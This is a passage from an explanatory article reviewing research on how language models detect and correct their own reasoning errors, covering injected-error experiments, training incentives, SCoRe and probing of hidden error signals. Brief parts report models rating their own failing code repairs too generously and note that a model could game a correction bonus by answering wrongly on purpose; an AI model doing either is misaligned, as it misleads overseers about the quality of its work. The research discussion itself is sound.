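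In ten of twelve tests, the model named the claim as wrong significantly more often with the best choice of speaker, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never named the error when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but did so in 87% of cases when a copy appeared in memory. A copy in a user's message raised the rate from 40% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B named the error in 77% of cases without a copy and improved little with one. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time, whoever appeared to have written it.

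Repeating the claim also tells the model where to look, which should help on its own, according to Tyen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the claim inside the model's own thoughts, and the rate rose by only 7 points, which could be chance. For Qwen2.5-72B, marking off the copy with neutral tags raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and putting it in memory raised it to 70%. So nearly half of the gain came from visibly setting the claim apart, and the rest came from its role as memory.

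The final answers barely changed. This seems to contradict Tsui, but Chen and colleagues told the models to check their reasoning in every version, including the one without a copy. After that instruction, models often worked out the right answer silently, and the speaker mainly affected whether they said the earlier claim was wrong. Each test had only 30 problems, so it could have missed moderate effects on the final answer.

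Chen and colleagues also argue that the role matters and "Wait" is incidental, because a user's message worked about as well without the word. But they put "Wait" in the user's turn, where the speaker had already changed. Tsui put it in the model's own turn, where it was the only change, so the two results are compatible.

### Errors the models made themselves

All of these tests present somebody else's error as the model's own. Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made in their own solutions and not corrected. When the same models were shown these errors in the user's turn, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

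| Source of errors | Model | Errors | Right when shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and school maths | Qwen2-7B | 198 | 6.1% |
| Competition and school maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 172 | 6.4% |
| Competition and school maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 274 | 9.9% |
| Factual questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 5.3% |
| Factual questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 130 | 10.8% |
| Other maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 138 | 4.3% |

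The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because the researchers selected errors that the model had not corrected, so its success rate in its own turn is zero by definition. A single success in the user's turn would give a blind spot of 100%.

Tsui treats the percentages as lower bounds on the share of a model's uncorrected errors that it knew enough to catch. Llama's 9.9% means about 27 successes out of 274. The other 247 errors may include some that Llama could never recognise, and others that it would catch if someone pointed to the faulty step or gave it more room to work. Llama might also have noticed a mistake but still not solved the problem, which counts as a failure. Success depended partly on difficulty, since the figures for the first three rows rose to between 10% and 13% without the two hardest sources of competition problems.

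Even the lower bound may be too high, because a second attempt can succeed by luck, without the model noticing an error in the first. Comparing these results with those from simply asking the question again would show how often this happens.

The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often, in everyday use, a model ignores errors it could catch. Injected errors mostly fall on problems the model can solve, as the 88% success rate on word problems with a user's error shows, while a model's own errors cluster on problems that are too hard for it. Small models working on hard mathematics do leave some errors that they could correct, but these could make up as little as a twentieth of their uncorrected mistakes, or a much larger share.

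Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiments suggest a higher share, since GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in a new session. But those models had to judge one isolated claim, which was often easy to check, whereas the models Tsui tested had to find the mistake in a whole solution and then solve the problem. This difference fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that much of the help comes from showing the model where the mistake is.

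Reasoning models also recover much less often from their own errors than from injected ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism*, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of ordinary GSM8K problems. It still gave the right final answer in about 11% of those cases (1.9% of all problems), the highest recovery rate for any model or data set in that test. On the same benchmark, the DeepSeek models recovered from most of the injected errors.

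### Why injected errors are easier to catch

Suppose a model would normally give 85 as the sum of 48 and 37, but an experimenter inserts 75 into its response. When the model redoes the sum, it gets a different number. If the model wrote 75 itself because that was its most probable answer, redoing the sum will probably give 75 again. The model's own error can still resemble an inserted one if 85 was the most probable answer but random sampling picked 75.

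In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a large difference of this kind. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training traces contained injected mistakes, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and by the correct step. They then compared how the models handled new injected errors with how they handled natural errors made by sister models trained on error-free traces.

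On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of its own natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the injected errors and 20% of its natural ones. In a sample of multiplication mistakes, the program that made the injected errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of each model's natural ones, so the same wrong step can be easy for a model to recognise in one context and hard in the context where the model tends to produce it.

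Recognising natural errors often didn't lead to correcting them either. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of them and corrected 40%. When it failed to correct one, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use the result to change its calculation. They did not look inside the models to test this.

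### Judging code the model has just written

The effect of authorship can also appear with natural errors, if the model only has to judge its work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models repaired faults in real software and rated the correctness of the repairs from 0 to 10. Automated tests determined which repairs worked. GPT-5's ratings of its own repairs separated working from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 when the repair was in one of its own earlier turns, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in the same turn.

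The ratings rose mainly for repairs that didn't work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, presenting them as its own work didn't raise its ratings in this way, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model in the prompt that it had written the code also made little difference. The bias therefore depends more on whether the model actually produced the text in that conversation than on whether it is told that it did.

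An AUROC of 0.89 is still high, so GPT-5 retained most of its ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. But the bias also appeared in reasoning models, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on it in the insecure-code test. A reasoning model with a small blind spot on injected errors may therefore still judge its own work less strictly than it would judge the same work in a new conversation.

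Tsui, Chen and colleagues, and Khullar and colleagues all tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show how large the gap is in the strongest models of 2026. Tsui's method is also hard to apply to most closed models, because their developers don't let outsiders write the beginning of the model's reply.

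## How training teaches models to continue and not to correct

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot for injected errors, while other models often have a large one, so training strongly affects what a model does after a false step. Developers usually train a language model in three stages: pretraining on a vast collection of text, fine-tuning on example conversations, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks. The first two stages give the model a lot of practice at continuing text but very little at correcting its own. Reinforcement learning can teach correction, but rewarding the right final answer does so only indirectly.

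### Pretraining on finished text

In pretraining, the model learns to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text x₁ … x_T, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The text's author wrote every prefix in this formula, but when the model generates text, the prefix is its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes that earlier work had proposed for models' false statements, and cites a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues for it.

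Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong when everything before them is right, and it has to write 20 steps. If it recovers after every mistake, it will write 0.2 wrong steps on average. If it never recovers, so that every step after the first mistake is wrong too, the average is

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 2.0, summed over t = 1 … 20

or ten times as many. If the training text contains no mistakes, both models can have exactly the same loss L, because the formula never tests what they do after one.

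Real text contains mistakes, but seldom together with their corrections. As Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, a writer who notices an error such as "48 + 37 = 75" will delete it before publishing. A writer who misses it will keep calculating with 75, so the published text contains the error without a correction. People do correct other people's errors in print, for instance in forum replies, which might help explain why models correct a user's mistakes more readily than their own.

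Pretraining still teaches some correction. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, on reasoning that contained planted errors. The models pointed out errors more often as pretraining went on. On one task, predicting what a program does, they also corrected errors more often, and they seemed to learn to flag errors before they learned to fix them.

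Self-correction phrases are common in training data. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched a training collection for phrases such as "let's recheck" that a small OLMo2 model used when it was about to fail. The median phrase appeared in about 57,000 documents, while phrases typical of the model's successful solutions appeared in about 950. They conclude that the model has seen such phrases many times but has not learned what to do after writing one.

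Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining would produce some errors even if the text contained none. Roughly, a model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or invalid. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This explains errors that the model can't tell from facts, but not why a model would continue from a step that its hidden states represent as false.

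### Demonstrations and rewards

Fine-tuning uses the same formula on conversations in which the assistant's replies are usually finished, correct answers. Tsui found almost none of the words that introduce a correction in ordinary fine-tuning datasets. A model trained on them learns to build on the text already in its own turn.

Reinforcement learning is the first stage in which the model regularly learns from prefixes it wrote itself. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), it makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in attempt i then gets the same credit:

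Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely. Suppose a model makes five attempts at the chair bill.

| Attempt | First sum | What follows | Answer | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | Correct multiplication | 510 | +1.22 |
| 2 | 75 | "Wait, that should be 85" | 510 | +1.22 |
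| 3 | 75 | Multiplies 75 by 6 | 450 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 75 | Multiplies 75 by 6 | 450 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 85 | Multiplies wrongly | 500 | −0.82 |

The false sum in attempt 2 gets as much credit as its correction, and the true sum in attempt 5 gets the same penalty as the bad multiplication after it. But on average, a first sum of 75 gets −0.14 and a first sum of 85 gets +0.20, so the reward does discourage the false sum. It also encourages the correction, but only because the model happened to write one in attempt 2. If all five attempts had failed, every credit would have been zero.

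*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that standard training with such rewards has no explicit mechanism for revising behaviour within an episode, so corrective habits emerge slowly through trial and error.

### Why guessing pays, and what that means for a step

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading also discourages models from admitting doubt. Suppose a model believes its best answer is right with probability p. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score from answering is

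p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which beats the zero for abstaining whenever p is above zero, however unsure the model is. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering pays only if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, not 2 as Kalai and colleagues write. They propose stating the threshold in each test's instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

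Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best. The rewards in the chair example have the same form. The argument establishes the best strategy under such grading, but not how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from the grading.

The argument carries over only partly from answers to steps. "I don't know" can never earn the point, but correcting a false step can. Take a step that has probability s of being wrong, and assume that a wrong step always ruins the answer. If the model reviews the step, it repairs a wrong one with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Reviewing improves the expected reward when

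s · f > (1 − s) · b

Rewarding the final answer encourages a model to check steps that are likely to be wrong, and an internal error signal would help it choose which ones to check. The reward discourages checking only if the model fixes too few errors or changes too many correct steps into wrong ones.

Grading only the final answer gives a model no direct reason to say that a step was wrong. A trace that leaves "48 + 37 = 75" uncorrected but still reaches the right answer, 510, earns the full reward. The models that Chen and colleagues told to audit their reasoning often reached the right answer without pointing out the error, although the reasoning models among them usually did point it out. When a model fails altogether, admitting it is closer to the "I don't know" case, and *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that such admissions are unstable under reinforcement learning.

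### A controlled test of missing corrections

Nobody knows exactly what text an ordinary model was trained on, so it is hard to test whether a lack of corrections in that text matters. Ye and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on school-style word problems generated by a program.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced these problems in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. Each problem links a set of quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a fictional school. Some quantities have given values, and the rest depend on others. The solution defines one quantity per sentence, in an order that lets each calculation use values already known. To keep the arithmetic easy, all calculations are modulo 23, so each result is the remainder after division by 23 (17 + 13 = 7). The harder set has over 90 trillion solution patterns, too many for a model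 of GPT-2's size to memorise.

The most common mistake is to start defining a quantity before defining the others it depends on. For example, if a film studio's total depends on two kinds of backpack, the model can't calculate it until it has defined both. If the model writes "Define Film Studio's Backpack as" before then, it can't erase the sentence.

In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues probed the last layer at this point, after the model had named the quantity but before it had given a value. The probe was nearly linear, with a small adjustment to the model's input layer. Across all the quantities in a problem, it was 99% accurate at identifying which ones the model could calculate next. When the model had made its first mistake, the probe flagged it only about 60% of the time. Most quantities are easy to classify, but the mistakes come from cases the model has already misjudged once. Ye and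 colleagues compare the 60% with the 50% expected from guessing, but random guessing would also flag half of the correct steps, and this probe flags very few of them.

In about 60% of cases, the hidden states contained a usable sign of the error just after the model committed to it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model represents the problem better at that point because naming a quantity directs its attention to the information required for the calculation.

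In the next experiment, software deleted each sentence the probe flagged and sampled a new one from the model, with up to ten retries per solution. Accuracy rose from 78% to 80% on the hardest problems in the easier test set, which needed 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in the training problems.

The alternative was to put corrections into the pretraining text. Before each sentence of a solution, with a set probability called the retry rate, the program inserted the name of a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct sentence. All pretraining runs in the comparison used the same number of tokens, so adding more mistakes reduced the number of problems a model saw.

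| Training | Accuracy on 23-operation problems |
|---|---|
| Error-free text | 78% |
| Error-free text, retrying when the probe flags an error | 80% |
| Pretraining with a retry rate of 5% | 84% |
| Pretraining with a retry rate of 20% | 92% |
| Pretraining with a retry rate of 50% | 94% |
| Error-free text, then low-rank fine-tuning (retry rate 20%) | 63–79% |
| Error-free text, then full fine-tuning (retry rate 20%) | 88% |

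With a retry rate of 50%, accuracy reached 95% when training excluded the inserted mistakes from the loss, so that the model learned only from what followed them. Including the mistakes in the loss did little harm. At a retry rate of 20%, the trained model went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the next sentence in its training text was still correct 80% of the time. Its solutions stayed about as short as before.

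The mistakes didn't have to be real. In a version that was easier to produce, the program took a quantity from later in the solution and inserted its name as a false start, even when the model could already have calculated it. This worked nearly as well at retry rates of 10% and 20%, but at 50%, average accuracy fell well below that of the model trained on error-free data. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning not to jump ahead, which prevents mistakes rather than repairing them.

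Low-rank fine-tuning, the cheap method that fails in the table, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, it learns

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 768 and a rank r of 8, this takes about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Ye and colleagues tried ranks up to 256 on the attention weights and gave the method plenty of training examples, but accuracy never rose clearly above the original 78%. At the lowest rank it fell to 63%, or to 74% if training skipped the inserted mistakes, which suggests that the model was partly learning to make them. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, worked. It used as much text as the original pretraining, though, so it amounted to a second round of pretraining.

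### Why detection came almost free

To predict the next token of an error-free solution, a model has to work out which quantities it can calculate next, which is the information the probe reads. Error-free text contains no mistakes, so predicting it never requires the model to use that information after one. In every training example, a value follows "Define … as", so the model has learned to supply one.

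Correcting a mistake also takes more than detecting it, because the model has to find a different quantity that it can calculate, whereas the probe only has to output yes or no. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the model must revise its internal computations to do this, since trying again from the previous sentence helped so little, but they did not examine those computations. In Part 2.1, they had found that some mistakes are systematic enough to predict before the model starts its solution, and such mistakes are likely to recur on a second try.

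Missed errors also limit what retrying can achieve. Suppose that at a difficult point the model picks a good quantity 30% of the time, and the probe catches 60% of the bad ones without ever raising a false alarm. If the model retries until the probe accepts a sentence, the accepted sentence is right with probability

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.52

because each new bad attempt has another chance to slip through. A perfect detector would bring this to 1. Ye and colleagues did find much larger gains when they replaced the probe with a perfect detector, so retrying isn't useless. It needs a better signal than this model's hidden states provided.

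Models with ordinary training show a similar gap between detecting and correcting. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) asked models to revise their answers on MalAlgoQA, a set of questions with definite right answers. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet four of the models were 1 to 2 points less accurate after revising. With an oracle guiding the revision, accuracy rose by only 3 to 6 points. On film reviews, where ratings are more subjective, the models changed wrong answers at most 1.6 times as often as right ones.

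### Why low-rank fine-tuning worked for Tsui

Ye and colleagues advise against using fine-tuning to teach correction. Tsui's result appears to contradict this advice, because low-rank fine-tuning removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot.

Ye and colleagues' base model was trained on data with no corrections of any kind, while Llama was trained on a large part of the web. If Llama resembles OLMo-2, pretraining had already taught it to point out some errors. Tsui's fine-tuning may therefore have brought out a skill that Llama had but seldom used in its own turn, whereas the same method would have had to build that skill from scratch in the synthetic experiment. Adding a single "Wait" also restored much of Llama's performance, which supports this reading.

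The tests also differed. Tsui measured recovery from injected errors, mostly on problems the model could solve, while Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on problems longer than any in training, where the mistakes were the model's own. Whether errors are injected or natural can matter a lot. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to recognise injected errors much better than natural ones.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text that includes corrections and one on text that doesn't, and then give both the same low-rank fine-tuning. If prior exposure to corrections is what matters, only the first model should improve much.

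### Teaching a second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used reinforcement learning to train self-correction directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems, told it that there might be an error, and asked for a second attempt. They first tried fine-tuning the model on its own answers. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

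| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

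Fine-tuning failed in two ways. One was again exposure bias, this time because the mistakes the model trained on differed from those it later made. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from an earlier version of itself but worse at correcting its current ones. Similarly, in coding, a model fine-tuned on paired answers repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the fine-tuned model and rose by 12.2 points for the SCoRe model.

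The other failure was that models learned not to change their first answer. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also taught them this. A model can maximise its reward on the training problems either by learning to correct mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the reward does not favour learning to correct.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward:

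bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, and α is ideally above 1. With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 2 to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2. In principle, a model could exploit this by deliberately answering wrongly first and then correcting itself, but first-attempt accuracy in mathematics rose under SCoRe. Without the bonus, the accuracy gain from the second attempt fell from 4.4 percentage points to 2.6. When the model was trained only on single attempts, its second attempt was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than its first, so rewarding right answers alone did not teach this model to revise its answers well.

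Nearly all of SCoRe's advantage over the untrained model comes from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems it fixed rose by 1.2 points, while the share it spoiled fell by 14.4. The untrained model fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones, so by the earlier inequality, revising would have improved its accuracy only on answers at least 76% likely to be wrong. For the SCoRe model, the threshold drops to about 14%. Both thresholds assume that a model's rates of fixing and spoiling answers stay the same however doubtful the answer is. A model with such a low threshold can benefit from even a fairly weak error signal, but the experiment doesn't show whether the SCoRe model relied on one or just became more cautious about changing answers.

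Later methods make the training more specific. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several, including one that trains checking and correcting separately, and concludes that feedback on outcomes is what makes them work. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains on the choice the model faces after writing 75. When a prefix ends in a wrong step, the method raises the probability of a correcting step and lowers the probability of the wrong step that would otherwise follow.

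### Whether reinforcement learning makes models use the signal

Rewarding a model for correct final answers can teach it to recover from a false step, with no separate reward for correction. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained Qwen3-0.6B this way on competition mathematics, with long reasoning switched off. They took 193 partial solutions, changed one digit in the last step of each, and let the model continue. It reached the right answer in 8.8% of cases before training and in 43% to 53%, depending on the run, after 100 training steps.

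Longer answers explain only a small part of this. Lin and colleagues lengthened the original model's answers more than fourfold by shifting its weights in one direction, without any reward. Recovery peaked at 17.9%, and a shift twice as large brought it down to 7.3%. Only 1% to 3% of the trained model's recoveries contained an explicit restart. About half of the recoveries mentioned the altered digit within the first 500 characters, and most contained no set phrase announcing a correction.

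Their analysis of the weights also fits Ye and colleagues' view that correction requires widespread changes. In the first 20 steps, training mainly made the reasoning longer. After that, average length levelled off, but recovery and accuracy kept improving. About 60% of the weight changes shared by separate runs between steps 20 and 60 lay outside the 128 strongest directions in each weight matrix, so a rank-128 update could not capture them.

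Results are less encouraging for failures that arise naturally. Wang and Chen trained OLMo2-1B on school word problems with the same kind of reward. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, partly because the model rarely used the required answer format at first. They identified a set of phrases that predicted failure, many of them about rechecking or having found a mistake. The share of attempts containing these phrases stayed between 5% and 7% throughout training. The success rate of those attempts rose only as fast as overall accuracy, so training did not specifically teach the model to repair them. Late in training, attempts containing "Let's recheck" reached the right answer 5.6% of the time.

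Wang and Chen acknowledge that the phrase may only be a sign that an attempt is going badly. But the problems were not always too hard for the model, since for 46% of the questions where an attempt contained one of these phrases, another of its five attempts was right.

Wang and Chen then collected 35 million tokens of text containing the phrases and trained the model on them before repeating the reinforcement learning. "Let's recheck" became almost four times as common, but its success rate rose only to 6.3%. The same approach worked much better for missing skills. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B failed every time it wrote "the inverse of A", a matrix operation. Afterwards, it succeeded half the time. Wang and Chen explain that inverting a matrix follows a definite procedure that a model can learn from text, while rechecking helps only if the model can tell what went wrong in the particular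 problem.

The two studies fit the pattern from the blind-spot experiments. Qwen3-0.6B recovered after someone else changed a digit in a solution that had been going well, whereas OLMo2-1B was stuck in difficulties it had created itself. Qwen3-0.6B had also learned long reasoning before the experiment, so some of its recovery may have been an existing ability that the short-answer format had suppressed.

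Neither study probed the hidden states, so it's unclear whether the models recovered better because they had started to act on an internal error signal or because they had become better at checking the visible text. *Right Makes Might* (2026) uses hidden states in training, but it rewards successful attempts for having similar hidden states and doesn't train the model to respond to signs of an error.

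Yuan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning does not close the gap between having an error signal and using it. They cite a probe that still predicted errors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even from the first step alone (AUROC 0.69). That model learned by imitating a larger one, so it is at best an indirect test of reinforcement learning. They report no attempt to steer or patch the model. A model that used its error signal to fix many mistakes could also still carry a readable signal on the mistakes it failed to fix. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training on the probe's feedback might close the gap, but they did not test this.

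## Which interventions turn the internal signal into better reasoning

Software outside a model can read an internal error signal and intervene, for instance by making the model try again. This only requires the signal to be accurate. For the model to correct itself, its later layers have to use the signal, so that changing the signal would change what the model writes next.

Yuan and colleagues tried both approaches on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy did not improve much in any of their four tests. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them.

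### Four tests of the error signal

In the steering test, they changed each hidden state h to

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component along the probe's direction, as in amnesic probing. Larger values reverse it, so α = 8 leaves a component seven times as large pointing the other way.

| Steering strength α | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
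|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

The largest gain was 4 points, for the 7B model at the strongest setting, which cost the 3B model 6 points.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled up to 12 attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 attempts, the 3B model did slightly better with this method than with random selection, and the 7B model did slightly worse.

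| Choosing among 12 attempts | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect chooser | 88% | 91% |

The researchers next asked the models to revise their answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models, and letting the probe choose between the original and the revision only restored the original accuracy. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. About 40% of the 3B model's answers were wrong, so these revisions fixed roughly one in forty of its wrong answers.

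The last test was activation patching, on problems that a model solved in some attempts but not in others. The researchers took hidden states from a correct trace and mixed them into a new attempt:

h′ = (1 − α) h(wrong) + α h(correct)

They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

| Change to the hidden states | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
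| Full replacement with correct states | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This conflicts with a flat claim that the signal has no causal role, but it is only weak evidence that the signal has one. Yuan and colleagues do not give the number of problems, but the percentages fit 15 problems for the 7B model and 23 for the 3B model. If that is right, the 7B model solved two more problems.

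### Whether the signal is only diagnostic

Neither choosing among finished traces nor asking for revisions edits the hidden states directly, so neither tests whether the signal is causal. The choices are poor because all 12 attempts are at the same problem, and the 3B model's probe is much worse at telling right from wrong attempts at one problem than at telling hard problems from easy ones. The failed revisions show that a model told to recheck its answer usually can't fix it, even when the error flag is always correct.

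Patching changes the hidden states, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to the error signal. A hidden state contains much of what the model needs to continue from that token, including which step it has reached and which number it has just written. Suppose one trace of the chair bill is at the equals sign after 48 + 37 while the other has already begun to multiply. A blend of their hidden states may match neither point in the calculation and leave the model unable to continue sensibly. The results fit this explanation, since an equal blend did far more harm than full replacement, which inserts states the model itself produced.

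The steering test has a different weakness because a probe's weights may point in an unsuitable direction. A probe can give weight to some numbers in the hidden state only because they cancel noise in others. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied 150 probes that predict whether a hidden state can lead to a right answer. They compared each probe's weights with a vector almost identical to the difference between the average states of the two classes. The typical angle between them was about 73 degrees for Llama 3.1 8B and 77 degrees for Qwen 2.5 7B, not far from the 90 degrees of unrelated directions. Steering along such weights would mostly change something other than the property the probe predicts.

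*ChainSearch* (2026) uses an artificial reasoning task to compare three kinds of steering. One follows a probe's weights, another follows the difference between average states,

v = E[h | correct] − E[h | incorrect]

and the third optimises the steering vector directly. If only the probe's weights failed to change the reasoning, the failure would say little about whether the model uses information about correctness.

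It also matters whether an intervention strengthens or weakens the error signal. If the signal prompts a model to check its work, subtracting it should make the reasoning worse, and strengthening it would be the more informative test. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related test that steered models along a direction for confidence after they had proposed a wrong answer to a problem they could also answer correctly. The models recovered slightly more often when confidence was lowered and slightly less often when it was raised. These small effects suggest that something like doubt can influence whether a model reconsiders.

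Yuan and colleagues' tests therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one in their title, namely that subtracting this probe's direction is not a practical way to improve these two models. The tests leave open whether training could teach a model to respond to the signal.

### Right answers from chains that went wrong

Other patching experiments have worked much better. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the answer. They copied the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning over the hidden state of the last token in the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. The model then continued without further changes.

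| Share of problems answered correctly | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Answer only, with the best patch for each problem | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's reasoning ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems. For all but six of them, patching in some hidden state from that same reasoning led to the right answer. On average, 13% of the patches from a failed chain succeeded, a lower share than for correct chains. In about 82% of comparisons between a correct and a failed chain, the correct chain had the higher share of successful patches.

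The 99.5% is a best case, because the search used the known answer to decide which patches had worked. A chain of 170 tokens allows about 2,700 patches, so some could succeed by luck. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still worked. The content of the hidden state therefore accounts for most successes. The control doesn't show how many problems would have had at least one success if every patch had been random.

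Many successful patches also seem to have given the model a second attempt at the problem. When a patch led Llama to write out full reasoning, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only a number. States from the first quarter of a chain worked 34% of the time, compared with 22% for states from the last quarter. In one problem, Imma feeds three cats 60 grams each twice a day, and the model has to work out how long 720 grams will last. In its original reasoning, the model counted only one cat and answered six days. A patch taken about a dozen tokens into that reasoning, probably before the mistake, made the model divide 720 by 360 and answer two days.

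When given enough room to write, the model solved 80% of the problems with patching from a single early location, the same for every problem. This was close to the 84.6% it solved by reasoning normally. The patch may mainly have switched the model from answering immediately to working through the problem.

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that had led to the right answer when patched, c⁺, and those that hadn't, c⁻. They then combined the averages into a direction for that question,

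d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

and rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt, z, to point along d while keeping its length:

z′ = ‖z‖ · d / ‖d‖

They did this once, before the model wrote anything.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Tokens written (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% | 1, 1 |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% | 197, 245 |
| Rotation towards the question's own d | 85% | 86% | 19, 19 |
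| Rotation towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% | 4, 6 |
| Rotation towards the average d for the task | 46% | 50% | 8, 15 |

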